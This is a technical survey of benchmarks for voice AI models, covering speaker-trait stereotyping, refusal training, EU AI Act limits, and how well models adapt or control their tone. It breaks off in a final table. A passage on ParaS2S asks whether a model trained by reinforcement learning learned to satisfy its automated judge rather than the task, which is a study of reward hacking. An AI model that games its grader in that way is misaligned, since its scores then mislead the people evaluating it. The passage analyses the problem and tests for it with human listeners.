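Ambilduke and colleagues built the BASIS-Bench benchmark to distinguish requested adaptation from stereotyping. Each test has four versions, because the model receives either the recording or its transcript, and the prompt may or may not state the speaker's age or gender. If a model fails with the recording alone but succeeds once the prompt states the trait, it can adapt to the trait but either did not recognise it from the voice or did not use it.

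For gender, the model has to tailor its answer to the speaker by choosing between two options that differ by sex or gender, such as a men's and a women's bicycle saddle. For stereotyping, the speaker says something neutral and the model picks a likely continuation. If a woman says she had to stop at the roadside to repair her car, the stereotypical continuation would be that she can't manage it alone. Ambilduke and colleagues took these items from an older dataset, Spoken StereoSet, and kept 67 of its 106 items on age and 242 of its 489 on gender. In one of the discarded items, a woman dresses up for a company gala, and the continuation marked as stereotypical is that she wears a dress.

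The stereotyping score is 100 when a model picks stereotypical and opposite continuations equally often, and 0 when it always picks the same kind. If irrelevant answers are negligible, the score is twice the percentage of the kind it picks less often. Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotypical continuation for elderly speakers 85.3% of the time when the prompt gave their age, so its score was 2 × 14.7 = 29.4.

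| Model | Right answer for women, voice only (%) | Right answer for men, voice only (%) | Stereotyping score for elderly speakers, voice only | The same, with age stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5 | 95.6 | 50.8 | 87.8 | 55.8 |
| MOSS-Audio | 92.7 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 81.6 | 40.1 | 92.3 | 29.4 |
| Voxtral | 74.8 | 26.4 | 97.6 | 48.6 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 69.6 | 36.3 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
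| Qwen2.5-Omni | 66.8 | 40.8 | 94.6 | 65.4 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 66.5 | 33.9 | 97.2 | 62.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.3 | 42.7 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

The high scores for women are not evidence that the models used the voice, because the models chose the woman's answer about 78% of the time when given only the transcript of a health question. They chose it 82.6% of the time with a woman's voice, but chose the man's answer only 31.9% of the time with a man's voice. MOSS-Audio, which identifies gender correctly 99.2% of the time, still gave most men the women's answer. When the prompt stated the gender, nearly all the answers were right.

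The age test can mislead in the same way. It counts a playful style as correct for children and an expert style as correct for adults. When the models heard speech instead of reading a transcript, they all shifted towards the playful style, whoever was speaking. Accuracy rose by 61.1 points for children and fell by 47.2 points for adults, so a test with only child voices would have made the models appear to adapt very well. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training on speech favours a conversational manner, which resembles the style for children.

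The models look fair on stereotyping when they have only the voice. For Voxtral this is partly because it rarely recognises elderly speakers, and its score halved when the prompt gave their age. MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni do recognise them (96.3% and 88.1%), but their scores fell just as sharply when the prompt gave the age, so recognition alone did not make them use the trait. A fair score from a model that cannot hear age, or does not act on it, may disappear when a developer improves its hearing. An agent that receives the caller's date of birth from a customer record already has the age, as these models did when the prompt stated it. The test has roughly 120 clips of elderly speakers, so small departures from an even split mean little, but the drops after the prompt stated the age are far too large to be chance.

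### The same words in different voices

Researchers test whether voice alone changes a model's answer by keeping the words the same and varying the speaker. Holtermann and colleagues collected 1,370 recordings, matching each woman's clip with a man's clip that had the same words, a similar length, and a speaker of similar age and accent. They asked eight models which of two terms better described the speaker, for example "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional". Each model answered almost 100,000 times, across 24 pairs of terms and three wordings of the prompt.

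The effect size is a log odds ratio, which is zero if the speaker's gender makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest, 0.63 for professions and 0.34 for adjectives. At 0.63, a model that chose "lawyer" for half of the women would choose it for 65% of the men. The equivalent figure for an adjective at 0.34 is 58%. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant effect. Models that recognised gender well tended to stereotype more, so a benchmark that rewards gender recognition may also reward a precondition for bias. Changing the pitch of the voice changed the strength of the stereotypes, which is good evidence that the models responded to the sound.

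These questions have no correct answer, since nobody can tell whether someone is a lawyer from eleven seconds of everyday speech. A model forced to choose may fall back on a stereotype that it would not express in conversation. Holtermann and colleagues also had models write profiles of two speakers, a man and a woman who said the same thing. Gemini's odds of using "authoritative" were about ten times higher for the man, and its odds of using "collaborative" were about five times higher for the woman. But the models heard both voices together, which encourages a comparison that would not arise with a single caller.

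Whether voice makes bias worse than text depends on the comparison. Holtermann and colleagues found less bias when they replaced the voice with a transcript and a typically male or female name. For professions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's log odds ratio dropped from 0.63 to 0.23. Ambilduke and colleagues found that recordings and transcripts gave similar results, and that a written label usually produced more stereotyping than the voice did. Both results can be true because a name is a weaker hint than a label like "female speaker", and the two teams mostly tested different models.

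Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested whether some callers get worse advice, which is closer to measuring harm. They cloned voices with six accents, one man and one woman for each, and used them to ask the same 40 questions with and without hesitations. Three models gave 2,880 answers in total, and a text-only judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored them without information about the speaker.

On average, accent made no significant difference to helpfulness. Answers to women with Eastern European accents had the lowest mean score, 3.15 out of 5, and answers to women with southern British accents had the highest, 3.62. In direct comparisons, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142 times (p = 0.007). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team singled out the worst of six accents after seeing the results. Multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives about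 0.04. The tone hardly differed, and 88% of the comparisons on respect were ties. Poor answers were usually short and generic rather than rude.

Human raters saw a larger gap. Eighteen people chose the best and worst of four answers in 420 trials. Based on their choices, a rater would prefer the answer to the American voice over the answer to the Eastern European one about 64% of the time. They ranked the answers to the Indian-accented voices highest, so the gap is not simply an advantage for native speakers. With two voices per accent, the cause may also be a particular speaker or a fault in the cloning. The weaker models gave almost all of the 879 poor answers, while Qwen3-Omni gave four.

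Other tests show how much the result depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) gave eight models open-ended tasks using real speech and measured how far the distribution of their answers shifted with the speaker's accent. Only two of the 40 scores exceeded 10, both from DeSTA (27.4 and 19.7). Qwen2-Audio shifted significantly on three of the five tasks. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken version of a question set about social stereotypes, Qwen2-Audio's answers hardly varied with gender or accent, whereas LLaMA-Omni's varied significantly. Yet LLaMA-Omni showed no significant gender bias in the study by Holtermann and colleagues. Finding no bias on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will show none on another. The order of the answer options can also affect a model's choice, so *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) varies it along with the speaker's language, accent and gender.

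### Refusing to identify a speaker or guess a trait

Developers treat some of these inferences as risks and train their models to decline them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for its first model with built-in voice, listed two such risks, one of which was identifying a speaker by voice. The company trained the model to refuse these requests but still attribute famous quotations, which can be identified from the words alone. It measured both correct refusals and correct answers, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusals. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers rose from 70% to 83%.

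The other risk was that the model would guess at a speaker's traits. OpenAI distinguished traits that a recording cannot establish, such as intelligence, religion or criminal history, from those it plausibly can, such as accent. The model was supposed to refuse to guess at the former and to hedge on accent, for instance by saying that someone sounds British. Its share of suitable responses rose from 60% to 84%.

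OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July for its new voice models, covers the subject in less detail. Internal and external testers tried to provoke bad behaviour in areas including child-like voices, speaker identification and sensitive traits. They began before any safety training and ran two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. The company reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes, but it gives no scores for these three areas, so outsiders cannot compare the new models with GPT-4o on them.

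A model that refuses to name a speaker's trait may still be influenced by that trait in its other answers. Holtermann and colleagues found that GPT-4o's audio version always declined to state the speaker's gender. It was also the exception to their finding that voice produces more stereotyping than text. The safeguard may have helped, but one model is not enough evidence to tell. Testers need to measure both how often a model refuses and how its answers to ordinary questions vary with the speaker's voice.

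### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further than company policy in workplaces and educational institutions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that infer emotions in these settings, except for medical or safety reasons. This bars a call centre from using software to track its employees' mood from their voices. The ban also appears to cover a school's voice tutor that infers a pupil's frustration, however well the model scores on emotion benchmarks, but not a bank's agent that notices a customer's hesitation, because the customer is not at work. Under the Act's preamble, detecting a raised voice or a whisper is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

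Article 5 also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, which can include the voice, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list, so the ban does not stop an agent from estimating whether a caller is a child. An agent that used accent to infer a caller's race, however, would be doing what the Act prohibits. The ban does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so researchers can still build test sets for bias.

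## Answering in a way that fits how the user spoke

A voice agent that detects a caller's hesitation still has to adjust its words and, if it replies in speech, its tone. Judging tone takes human listeners or software that can process audio, so many benchmarks of this step grade only the words.

### Benchmarks that grade the words of the reply

*Advancing Large Language Models to Capture Varied Speaking Styles and Respond Properly* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2024) uses StyleTalk, a dataset in which the same sentence is spoken in different styles and each version has its own reply. The model trained on it beat text-only systems and earlier speech models. The model writes its reply as text with a style label, and Yang and colleagues point out that the labels come from the short list that one text-to-speech service supports. StyleTalk cannot be used to test models that answer in speech.

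In *SD-Eval*, Ao, Wang and colleagues (2024) grouped 7,303 recordings from eight public datasets by the cue that should shape the reply: the speaker's emotion, accent or age, or the background sound. To limit the lexical shortcut, they dropped emotional clips whose words and voice were both positive or both negative. They then built three systems on the same language model and trained them on similar data. One received only a transcript, another the recording, and the third the true transcript with a label such as "happy". People rated the replies to 200 recordings, 50 from each group. The table shows the average ratings (higher is better).

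| System receives | Emotion | Accent | Age | Background sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 5.05 | 6.71 | 6.51 | 6.62 |
| Recording | 6.31 | 7.95 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| True transcript and label | 7.29 | 8.30 | 7.44 | 8.13 |

The speech model, which received the recording, beat the transcript-only system in every group, so it used something in the sound. A cascade can do better than the speech model if it has an emotion classifier. When GPT-4o graded the emotion replies out of 10, the transcript-only system scored 4.47, the speech model scored 5.30, and a system that received a transcript plus the emotion predicted by emotion2vec scored 6.13. The recordings are acted, which makes their emotions easier to classify than those in phone calls.

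The emotion group includes RAVDESS, whose two sentences contain little to respond to. In one example, a speaker says angrily that kids are talking by the door, and the suggested reply sympathises about the noise and offers to quiet the children. But the speaker did not mention noise, and the assistant cannot quiet anyone. A grader who knows the label "angry" may still reward the reply for its sympathy.

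Ao and colleagues also compared ways of grading replies. Older measures such as BLEU count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, but a good reply can use entirely different words. These measures had rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.34 with human ratings. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.61, which is one reason later benchmarks use language models as graders.

*VoxDialogue* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added cues such as speaking rate, volume and emphasis, but it also evaluates only the text of the reply. StepEval-Audio-Paralinguistic, from the Chinese company StepFun, has models reply in speech. According to the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), a recogniser transcribes the replies and a text model grades the transcripts. Step-Audio 2 scored 83.09, and the company's earlier Step-Audio-AQAA scored 36.91. The test has 11 tasks with 50 recordings each, so one reply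 is worth two points on a task, but the overall gap of 46 points is far too large to be chance.

Step-Audio 2 therefore chooses much better words when the answer depends on the voice. The scores don't measure how the model itself sounds, because its answers are transcribed before scoring. StepFun itself later used the same test in a suite for models that answer in text (*Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The test also covers mainly Chinese, as *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) points out.

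Suppose the bank's agent hears the customer's hesitant "yes" and answers, "Take your time. Shall we look at the payment together?" A grader who reads only the transcript gives this full marks even if the agent rattles it off in a bright sales voice, and gives no credit to an agent that says a plain "All right" slowly and warmly, leaving room for the customer to go on. *WavBench* (2026) criticizes SD-Eval and VoxDialogue for ignoring delivery in this way. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also states that transcripts miss properties that matter in live conversation, and StepFun now adds ratings from people who talk to the model in a mobile app.

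### S2S-Arena

*S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares spoken replies directly. Its 1,243 recordings fall into four levels, depending on whether the voice matters in the user's speech, the reply, or both.

| Level | Must use the user's voice | Must control its own voice | Example | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | No | No | Someone with a headache asks what could cause it | 81 |
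| L2 | Yes | No | A child asks how to plan a rainy day, and the advice should suit a child | 329 |
| L3 | No | Yes | The user asks for a tongue twister at three speeds | 475 |
| L4 | Yes | Yes | A cheerful user asks for a translation, which should sound cheerful too | 358 |

People selected or recorded 293 of these as a seed set. For the other 950, GPT-4o wrote the scripts and text-to-speech systems read them aloud, with no further filtering. In a manual check of 100 synthetic recordings, 90% matched their intended level and 93% carried the intended cue.

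A judge hears the request and two replies and must pick the better one, with no ties allowed. In a pilot on the seed set, 19 people made 432 such choices, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their choice 82.9% of the time (kappa 0.66). Two people judged a tenth of the pairs, and they agreed 83.7% of the time. The team therefore had Gemini judge all 1,001 comparisons in the main study, which used only the synthetic recordings.

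### From wins to Elo ratings

Jiang and colleagues turn these choices into Elo ratings, the scale that Artificial Analysis uses for listener preference. Every model starts at 1,000. Before a match between models A and B, the formula gives A's expected chance of winning from the two ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes in proportion to how surprising the result was:

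new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is 32. The table shows the final ratings, the share of all matches each model won, and separate ratings for each level.

| Model | Elo | Matches won | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1246.1 | 59.0% | 1072 | 1109 | 1136 | 1123 |
| GPT-4o-realtime | 1239.2 | 65.7% | 1064 | 1199 | 1242 | 1071 |
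| Doubao | 1231.9 | 67.9% | 1030 | 1164 | 1148 | 1206 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1148.2 | 58.3% | 1053 | 1086 | 1083 | 1094 |
| FunAudioLLM | 1088.3 | 51.0% | 958 | 1013 | 1056 | 1087 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1056.7 | 49.3% | 981 | 950 | 1130 | 1051 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 908.7 | 44.4% | 978 | 965 | 920 | 942 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 727.4 | 33.1% | 955 | 831 | 794 | 796 |
| SpeechGPT | 677.1 | 27.3% | 924 | 879 | 722 | 794 |
| Mini-Omni | 676.4 | 26.1% | 986 | 803 | 770 | 836 |

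Qwen2.5-Omni's Elo rating is 14.2 points higher than that of Doubao, ByteDance's voice model. This gives Qwen a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−14.2/400)), or 52%, of winning a match between them, but Doubao won 58% of their actual matches. Doubao also won 71% of its matches against GPT-4o-realtime, which won 66% of its matches against Qwen. The head-to-head results therefore rank Doubao first, GPT-4o-realtime second and Qwen third, the reverse of their Elo order.

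The two orders can differ because a rating reflects a model's results against all nine opponents, and the models did not face the same mix of opponents. The ratings also depend on the order of the matches. If Qwen and Doubao played once more and Doubao won, Qwen would lose 32 × 0.52, or 16.7 points, to Doubao. Doubao would then lead by 1248.6 to 1229.4, and the two models would swap first and third place.

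Direct matches do not settle the order either. The 1,001 comparisons were spread over 45 pairs of models, so an average pair met about 22 times. Between equal models, one could easily win 13 of 22 matches, or 59%, by luck. Jiang and colleagues resampled their matches 1,000 times, and the resampled rankings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original. That supports the broad order but not the order of the top three, because reversing the top three in a list of ten still leaves a correlation of 0.95.

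The three leaders are best treated as tied. GLM-4-Voice, FunAudioLLM and Kimi-Audio form a middle group, with LLaMA-Omni behind them and the other three far below. The three leaders won at least 94% of their matches against the bottom three.

### How scores shift by level and design

The best and worst models are 148 points apart at L1 and 520 at L3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as the task becomes harder, but some of the widening probably comes from differences in the number of matches. The synthetic set has 49 recordings at L1 and 395 at L3. If the matches followed that mix, each model had about ten at L1 and more than 80 at L3, and ratings that all start at 1,000 cannot move far in ten matches. L2 and L4 have similar numbers of recordings and similar spreads, 396 and 412 points.

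GPT-4o-realtime leads at L2 and L3 but drops to fifth at L4, where a model has to recognize the user's tone and answer in a fitting one. Doubao leads L4 by more than 80 points. From the cases they examined, Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-realtime focuses on accurate, practical answers, while Doubao has less knowledge but speaks more colloquially and expressively. In another case, Kimi-Audio lost to the much weaker SpeechGPT because Kimi-Audio's voice sounded feeble.

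The team also draws conclusions about model design, but no two of the models differ in only one part. They credit flow matching, which turns random noise into speech in steps, for expressive voices because Doubao beats LLaMA-Omni at L4, yet their table lists Doubao's design as unknown. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio are easier to compare, since both have a Whisper encoder, a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size and similar decoders. Kimi-Audio also rounds the encoder's output to the nearest entries in a codebook. It trails Qwen2.5-Omni by 159 points at L2, where the model has to hear the user's tone, and by only 6 at L3. That fits the idea that rounding blurs tone, but GLM-4-Voice also rounds and scores 1086 at L2, and the companies trained their models on different data.

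Cascades did well in this test. FunAudioLLM, which chains a speech recogniser, a 72-billion-parameter text model and a text-to-speech system, ranked above Kimi-Audio. In the human pilot, a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a text-to-speech system came second to GPT-4o-realtime, ahead of every open end-to-end model. Evidently, a system with a strong language model and a good voice can do well on many of the recordings even if it can't detect tone.

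### ParaS2S

An arena can rank models without showing whether any of them responds to tone. Yang and colleagues designed ParaS2S to test this with 300 synthetic contrastive pairs for each of four cues: emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. In one pair, a speaker says the city is planning to build a new mall nearby, once happily and once angrily. A suitable reply would congratulate the happy speaker but ask the angry one what worries them.

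A language model wrote the sentences, then drafted a reply to each version and discarded the sentence if the two replies were similar. This removed questions such as who the president is. The model also removed sentences that sound odd in one of the two voices, such as a man asking for cervical cancer screening. The team checked only the synthetic sentences for neutral wording, so a system that only reads the words should do better on the real clips from IEMOCAP and MELD.

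Yang and colleagues first tried letting an audio model judge the replies. It tended to infer the tone from the words, so they built a judge that works in steps:

1. Whisper transcribes the user's speech and the reply.
2. Small classifiers label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. The team trained them on the same sentences spoken in many styles, so that the words could not give the answer away.
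3. AudioReasoner, an audio model instructed to ignore the words, describes the tone of the reply in a phrase.
4. GPT-4.1 reads all of this and rates how well the reply fits, from 1 to 5, following written guidelines.

When scoring the benchmark itself, the team skips the second step and gives GPT-4.1 the true labels. To check the judge, three experts rated replies to 200 prompts for each cue, and the team discarded ratings where all three disagreed. The table shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, averaged over the four cues.

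| What the judge uses | Correlation |
|---|---|
| gpt-audio listening to both recordings | 0.618 |
| Transcripts and true labels for the user's voice | 0.757 |
| The same, plus a description of the reply's tone | 0.776 |
| The same, plus an emotion label for the reply | 0.743 |
| Transcripts, predicted labels for the user's voice, description of the reply's tone | 0.723 |
| The same, with classifiers trained on sentences that never repeat | 0.701 |

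The step-by-step judge clearly beats gpt-audio, even when it has to predict the user's emotion. Emotion labels for the reply make the judge worse, probably because a good agent sounds reassuring or apologetic, which doesn't match categories such as anger or fear.

However, the judge hardly uses the sound of the reply. With the true labels for the user's voice and only the words of the reply, it reaches 0.757. Adding a description of the reply's tone raises this by 0.019, with the largest gain on sarcasm. In another test, four text-to-speech systems, from flat to expressive, spoke the same well-chosen replies. The experts' average scores ranged from 3.97 for the flattest voice to 4.47 for the most expressive. The judge ranked the voices in the same order, but its scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.65, less than half the experts' spread. A ParaS2S score therefore mostly reflects the words of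 the reply and only slightly the voice.

### Why ignoring the tone scores about 3

A model that congratulates both speakers on the new mall gets about 5 for the happy version and 1 for the angry one, which averages 3. A vague reply such as "Oh, tell me more" may get 3 for each version. An average near 3 on the pairs therefore means that the model gave no sign of hearing the difference.

The scores in the table run from 1 to 5. The listeners' scores come from a separate test with ten people. The judge scored GPT-4o's responses from OpenAI's audio API, while the listeners scored its responses from ChatGPT's voice mode.

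| System | Judge, synthetic pairs | Judge, overall | Listeners, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade that ignores tone | 3.02 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| Gemini | 3.45 | 3.55 | – |
| GPT-4o | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | 3.22 | 3.29 | – |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.23 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.68 | 2.77 | – |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.89 | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Kimi-Audio, trained on demonstrations | 4.08 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
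| Kimi-Audio, after reinforcement learning | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.30 |
| Upper reference | 4.71 | 4.73 | 4.92 |

The cascade scores 3.02 on the pairs, as expected from the arithmetic, and 3.49 on the real clips, where the words often reveal the emotion. The upper reference is a language model that receives the true transcript and true style label and speaks through an expressive text-to-speech system.

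On the synthetic pairs, the cascade scores 3.02 and the upper reference 4.71. Gemini, the best commercial model tested, scores 3.45, closing about a quarter of that gap. GPT-4o closes about 16% of it, and GLM-4-Voice almost none. Both commercial models improve on the cascade most for emotion, then for gender. On sarcasm, GPT-4o scores slightly below the cascade. A quarter of the items reward adapting to the speaker's gender, though there may be good reasons for a model not to do this. Yang and colleagues did not test the voice models that led the rankings in December 2026.

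### Training a model to earn the judge's approval

Yang and colleagues then used the judge to improve Kimi-Audio. They began with ordinary training on demonstrations. To make the demonstrations, a language model wrote a suitable reply to each prompt, a text-to-speech system read each reply ten times, and people picked the best readings. The judge's overall score for Kimi-Audio rose from 2.35 to 3.96 after this training.

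The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. This needs thousands of quick judgements, and the step-by-step judge is too slow to provide them. The team therefore had the partly trained model answer 10,000 prompts 32 times each, scored the 320,000 replies with the judge, and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Omni to predict the scores directly from the recordings. This copy served as the reward model.

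During training, Kimi-Audio gave eight replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The method, called GRPO, compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the eight scores are 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.5. A reply with a score of 5 has an advantage of 1.33, so the model becomes more likely to answer that way. A reply with a score of 1 has an advantage of −1.33 and becomes less likely. If all eight replies ignore the user's tone equally, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so it had to be trained on demonstrations first. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement after only five hours of demonstrations, but after 20 hours it produced a better model than 100 hours of demonstrations alone.

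A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept Kimi-Audio's general abilities largely intact. Without the penalty, its score on VoiceBench, a test of everyday questions and instructions, dropped sharply.

The final model scored 4.38, almost 11% more than after demonstrations alone. (Its six category scores average 4.35, so the printed total may contain a small error.)

### Did the model learn the task or the judge?

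The reward model imitates the judge that gave the 4.38 score. Both use the same transcriber, tone describer, text model and guidelines, but the training version predicts the user's emotion while the benchmark version receives the true label. The training and test prompts also come from the same procedure, although their topics and voices differ. The model could therefore have learned to score well with this judge without giving responses that other judges or human listeners would rate more highly.

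To check this, ten people who had not seen the guidelines rated how naturally each reply fitted the prompt, on 30 prompts for each of the four cues and each of the two sets of real clips. They gave the final model 4.30, the model trained only on demonstrations 4.00, and GPT-4o's voice mode 3.56. The final model's gain of 0.31 over the demonstration-only model is about three quarters of the gain the judge recorded. Listeners therefore heard most of the improvement, and the rest is probably an effect of training on the judge's own preferences.

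In the human test, the largest gain among the four cues was 0.57 points, for gender, and age gained only 0.12. Without the gender items, the average gain is about 0.26. The listeners rated the fit as a whole, so their scores don't show how much of the gain came from better words and how much from a better voice. Since the judge gives so little weight to the voice, the reward probably taught the model mainly what to say. All the prompts use cues the team trained the model on, so the test doesn't measure how it would handle other cues, such as a hesitant "yes".

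The listeners also gave several untrained models higher scores than the judge did. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary users are more tolerant than trained raters of replies that don't fit the speaker's tone. If so, ParaS2S scores overstate how much a typical user would mind such replies.

### Longer and live conversation

ParaS2S and S2S-Arena use single requests. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models in conversations of several turns, covering meaning, vocal cues and background sound. People compare pairs of replies and also mark each reply against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria.

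On the criteria, GPT-4o Realtime scored 88.6 for meaning and 73.8 for vocal cues. Six of the ten models scored lower on vocal cues than on meaning, and the other four, including Qwen-Omni-Turbo (76.1 for meaning and 78.8 for vocal cues), scored higher. Replies recorded by people scored 61.5 on vocal cues, below six of the models. The criteria and the raters probably favour thorough answers over natural ones, and the raters chose the longer of two replies 56.5% of the time. Du and colleagues found that when models had similar ratings, their Elo order sometimes contradicted their direct win rates, as it does at the top of S2S-Arena. They advise trusting only large rating gaps.

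*SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real two-person conversations. It cuts each one after a question, has a model answer, and compares that answer with the one the other person gave. It tests seven models, including GPT-realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on 5,419 excerpts.

| | People | GPT-realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Range over all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
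| Delay before answering (ms) | 742 | 2,182 | 1,154 | 959 to 2,724 |
| Started before the question ended | 33.8% | 23.6% | 0% | 0 to 58.1% |
| Length of answer (s) | 8.8 | 19.3 | 10.6 | 6.6 to 19.3 |
| Question and answer similar in energy (correlation) | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Question and answer similar in positivity (correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.03 to 0.29 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

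The range for early starts excludes GPT-audio-1.5, which does not work live. All seven models wait longer than people do. SPEARBench counts early starts as faults, but people started early more often than every model except Mini-Omni, so a model that never overlaps does not match human behavior.

When someone asks a question excitedly, the other person tends to sound excited too, but the models hardly do this. Thebaud and colleagues treat this as a weakness. That is right for a chat between friends, but an agent that answered a furious customer just as angrily would drive the customer away, even though it matched the human pattern. Software calculated all of these figures, and the team has not yet compared them with listeners' opinions.

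This objection applies less to pitch variation, because a flat voice suits few conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live comes close to human speech in pitch variation, but the other six models reach at most 0.22, about two thirds of the human figure. Part of the flatness may come from the preset voices that companies offer.

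## Controlling the model's own voice on instruction

Thebaud and colleagues measured the flat pitch in conversations where nobody had told the model how to sound. Users and developers can also ask for a particular voice, and testers can then compare the reply with the request.

Suppose the bank's customer is hard of hearing and asks the agent to speak slowly. If the agent says the next sentence slowly, it has produced a fixed style. If she asks it to read her payment reference at normal speed and slow down for the last four digits, it has to change its voice within one utterance. She probably also expects it to stay slow for the rest of the call without reminders. A model may manage one of these and fail at another, so most benchmarks test them separately. In S2S-Arena's expression level, which includes a tongue twister at three speeds, a judge only picks the better of two replies.

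### Measuring pitch, pace and loudness

Software can measure some properties of a reply directly. For pitch, it averages the fundamental frequency over the stretches where the vocal folds vibrate. The natural unit for a change is the semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys:

change in semitones = 12 × log₂(new frequency / old frequency)

A voice that moves from 200 to 224 cycles per second rises by 12 × log₂(1.12), or about 2 semitones. People hear pitch changes as ratios rather than differences, so the same 24-cycle rise from 100 is nearly 4 semitones.

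Pace in words per second is easy to compare when the words stay the same. A model that reads 18 words in 6 seconds and then in 4.8 has become 25% faster. Comparisons between different sentences are less reliable. "Reservation confirmation unavailable" has three words and 13 syllables, while "No, you can't" has three words and three syllables. A speaker who keeps to 5 syllables per second would therefore appear to speak more than four times as fast in the second sentence. Measuring pace in syllables per second avoids this problem.

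For loudness, the software squares every value of the sound wave, averages the squares and takes the root. This gives the root-mean-square amplitude A, and the change in decibels is

change in dB = 20 × log₁₀(new A / old A)

Doubling the amplitude adds 6 dB and halving it subtracts 6 dB. Some testers use LUFS, a broadcasting scale that adjusts for the ear's uneven sensitivity to low and high sounds. Testers can't use either scale to distinguish a raised voice from a quiet one with the volume turned up, because shouting also changes the timbre, which neither scale measures.

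Whispering needs its own measure, since very quiet speech is not a whisper if the vocal folds still vibrate. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu et al., 2026) counts a reply as whispered if less than 40% of it is voiced and its harmonics-to-noise ratio is below 6 dB. That ratio compares the regular part of the sound, which the vocal folds produce, with the breathy part. At 6 dB, the regular part has about four times the energy. The benchmark does not use an audio judge for this, partly so that a model that says "I'll whisper" in its normal voice fails.

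### Faster than what?

The instruction "speak faster" doesn't specify a speed, and models differ in how fast they normally speak. The tester therefore needs a reference utterance for comparison, preferably the same words spoken by the same model without the instruction.

*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) creates a reference by asking the model to read the text of each of its replies aloud at normal speed or volume. The reply passes if it is faster, slower, louder or quieter than that reading, as requested. Any difference counts, however small, so a model that ignores the instruction should pass about half the time. The reference can also bias the scores. If a model reads aloud more slowly than it chats, it will pass many "fast" tests and fail many "slow" ones without following either instruction. Its two scores would still add up to about 100%, so the scores for opposite instructions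 are best read together.

He and colleagues compare each reply to a whispered request with the system's median level on other tasks. They count the reply as quieter only if its amplitude is below 0.7 of that level, a drop of at least 3.1 dB. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) describes a test in which the user asks the model to say a sentence and then to repeat it in a particular style. The test scores only the second reading, but the first could serve as a reference.

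No formula can measure emotion, accent or whether a voice sounds like a pirate, so testers use a trained classifier, an audio judge or human listeners. Classifiers are weakest at measuring degrees of emotion. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *StyleBench* that the confidence of emotion classifiers often exceeds 0.95 even for mild emotion, so it cannot show whether a voice became sadder. They used human listeners to judge the degree of emotion instead.

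### SpeechParaling-Bench

*SpeechParaling-Bench*, published in April 2026, has 1,001 spoken queries in English and Chinese, covering about 100 vocal features in 13 groups, such as pitch, pauses, attitude and laughter. In the control task, the model repeats a sentence in a requested style, such as a child's voice. In the variation task, it has to change style within the sentence, for instance from a whisper to normal volume. In the adaptation task, a user speaks with emotion and the model has to reply fittingly without any style instruction.

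Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the sentences for the first two tasks and was told to match them to the requested style. For example, the request for a sad voice comes with a sentence about losing a game after a lot of hard work. This is a weakness because a judge that relies on the words may rate a flat reading as sad.

For each query, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares a model's reply with that of a fixed baseline system. It rates both from 0 to 3 and names a winner. The team varies the order of the recordings because judges can favour a recording for its position. A win earns the model one point and a tie half a point. The table shows each model's points as a percentage of the maximum.

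| Model | Chinese: overall | Control | Variation | Adaptation | English: overall | Control | Variation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
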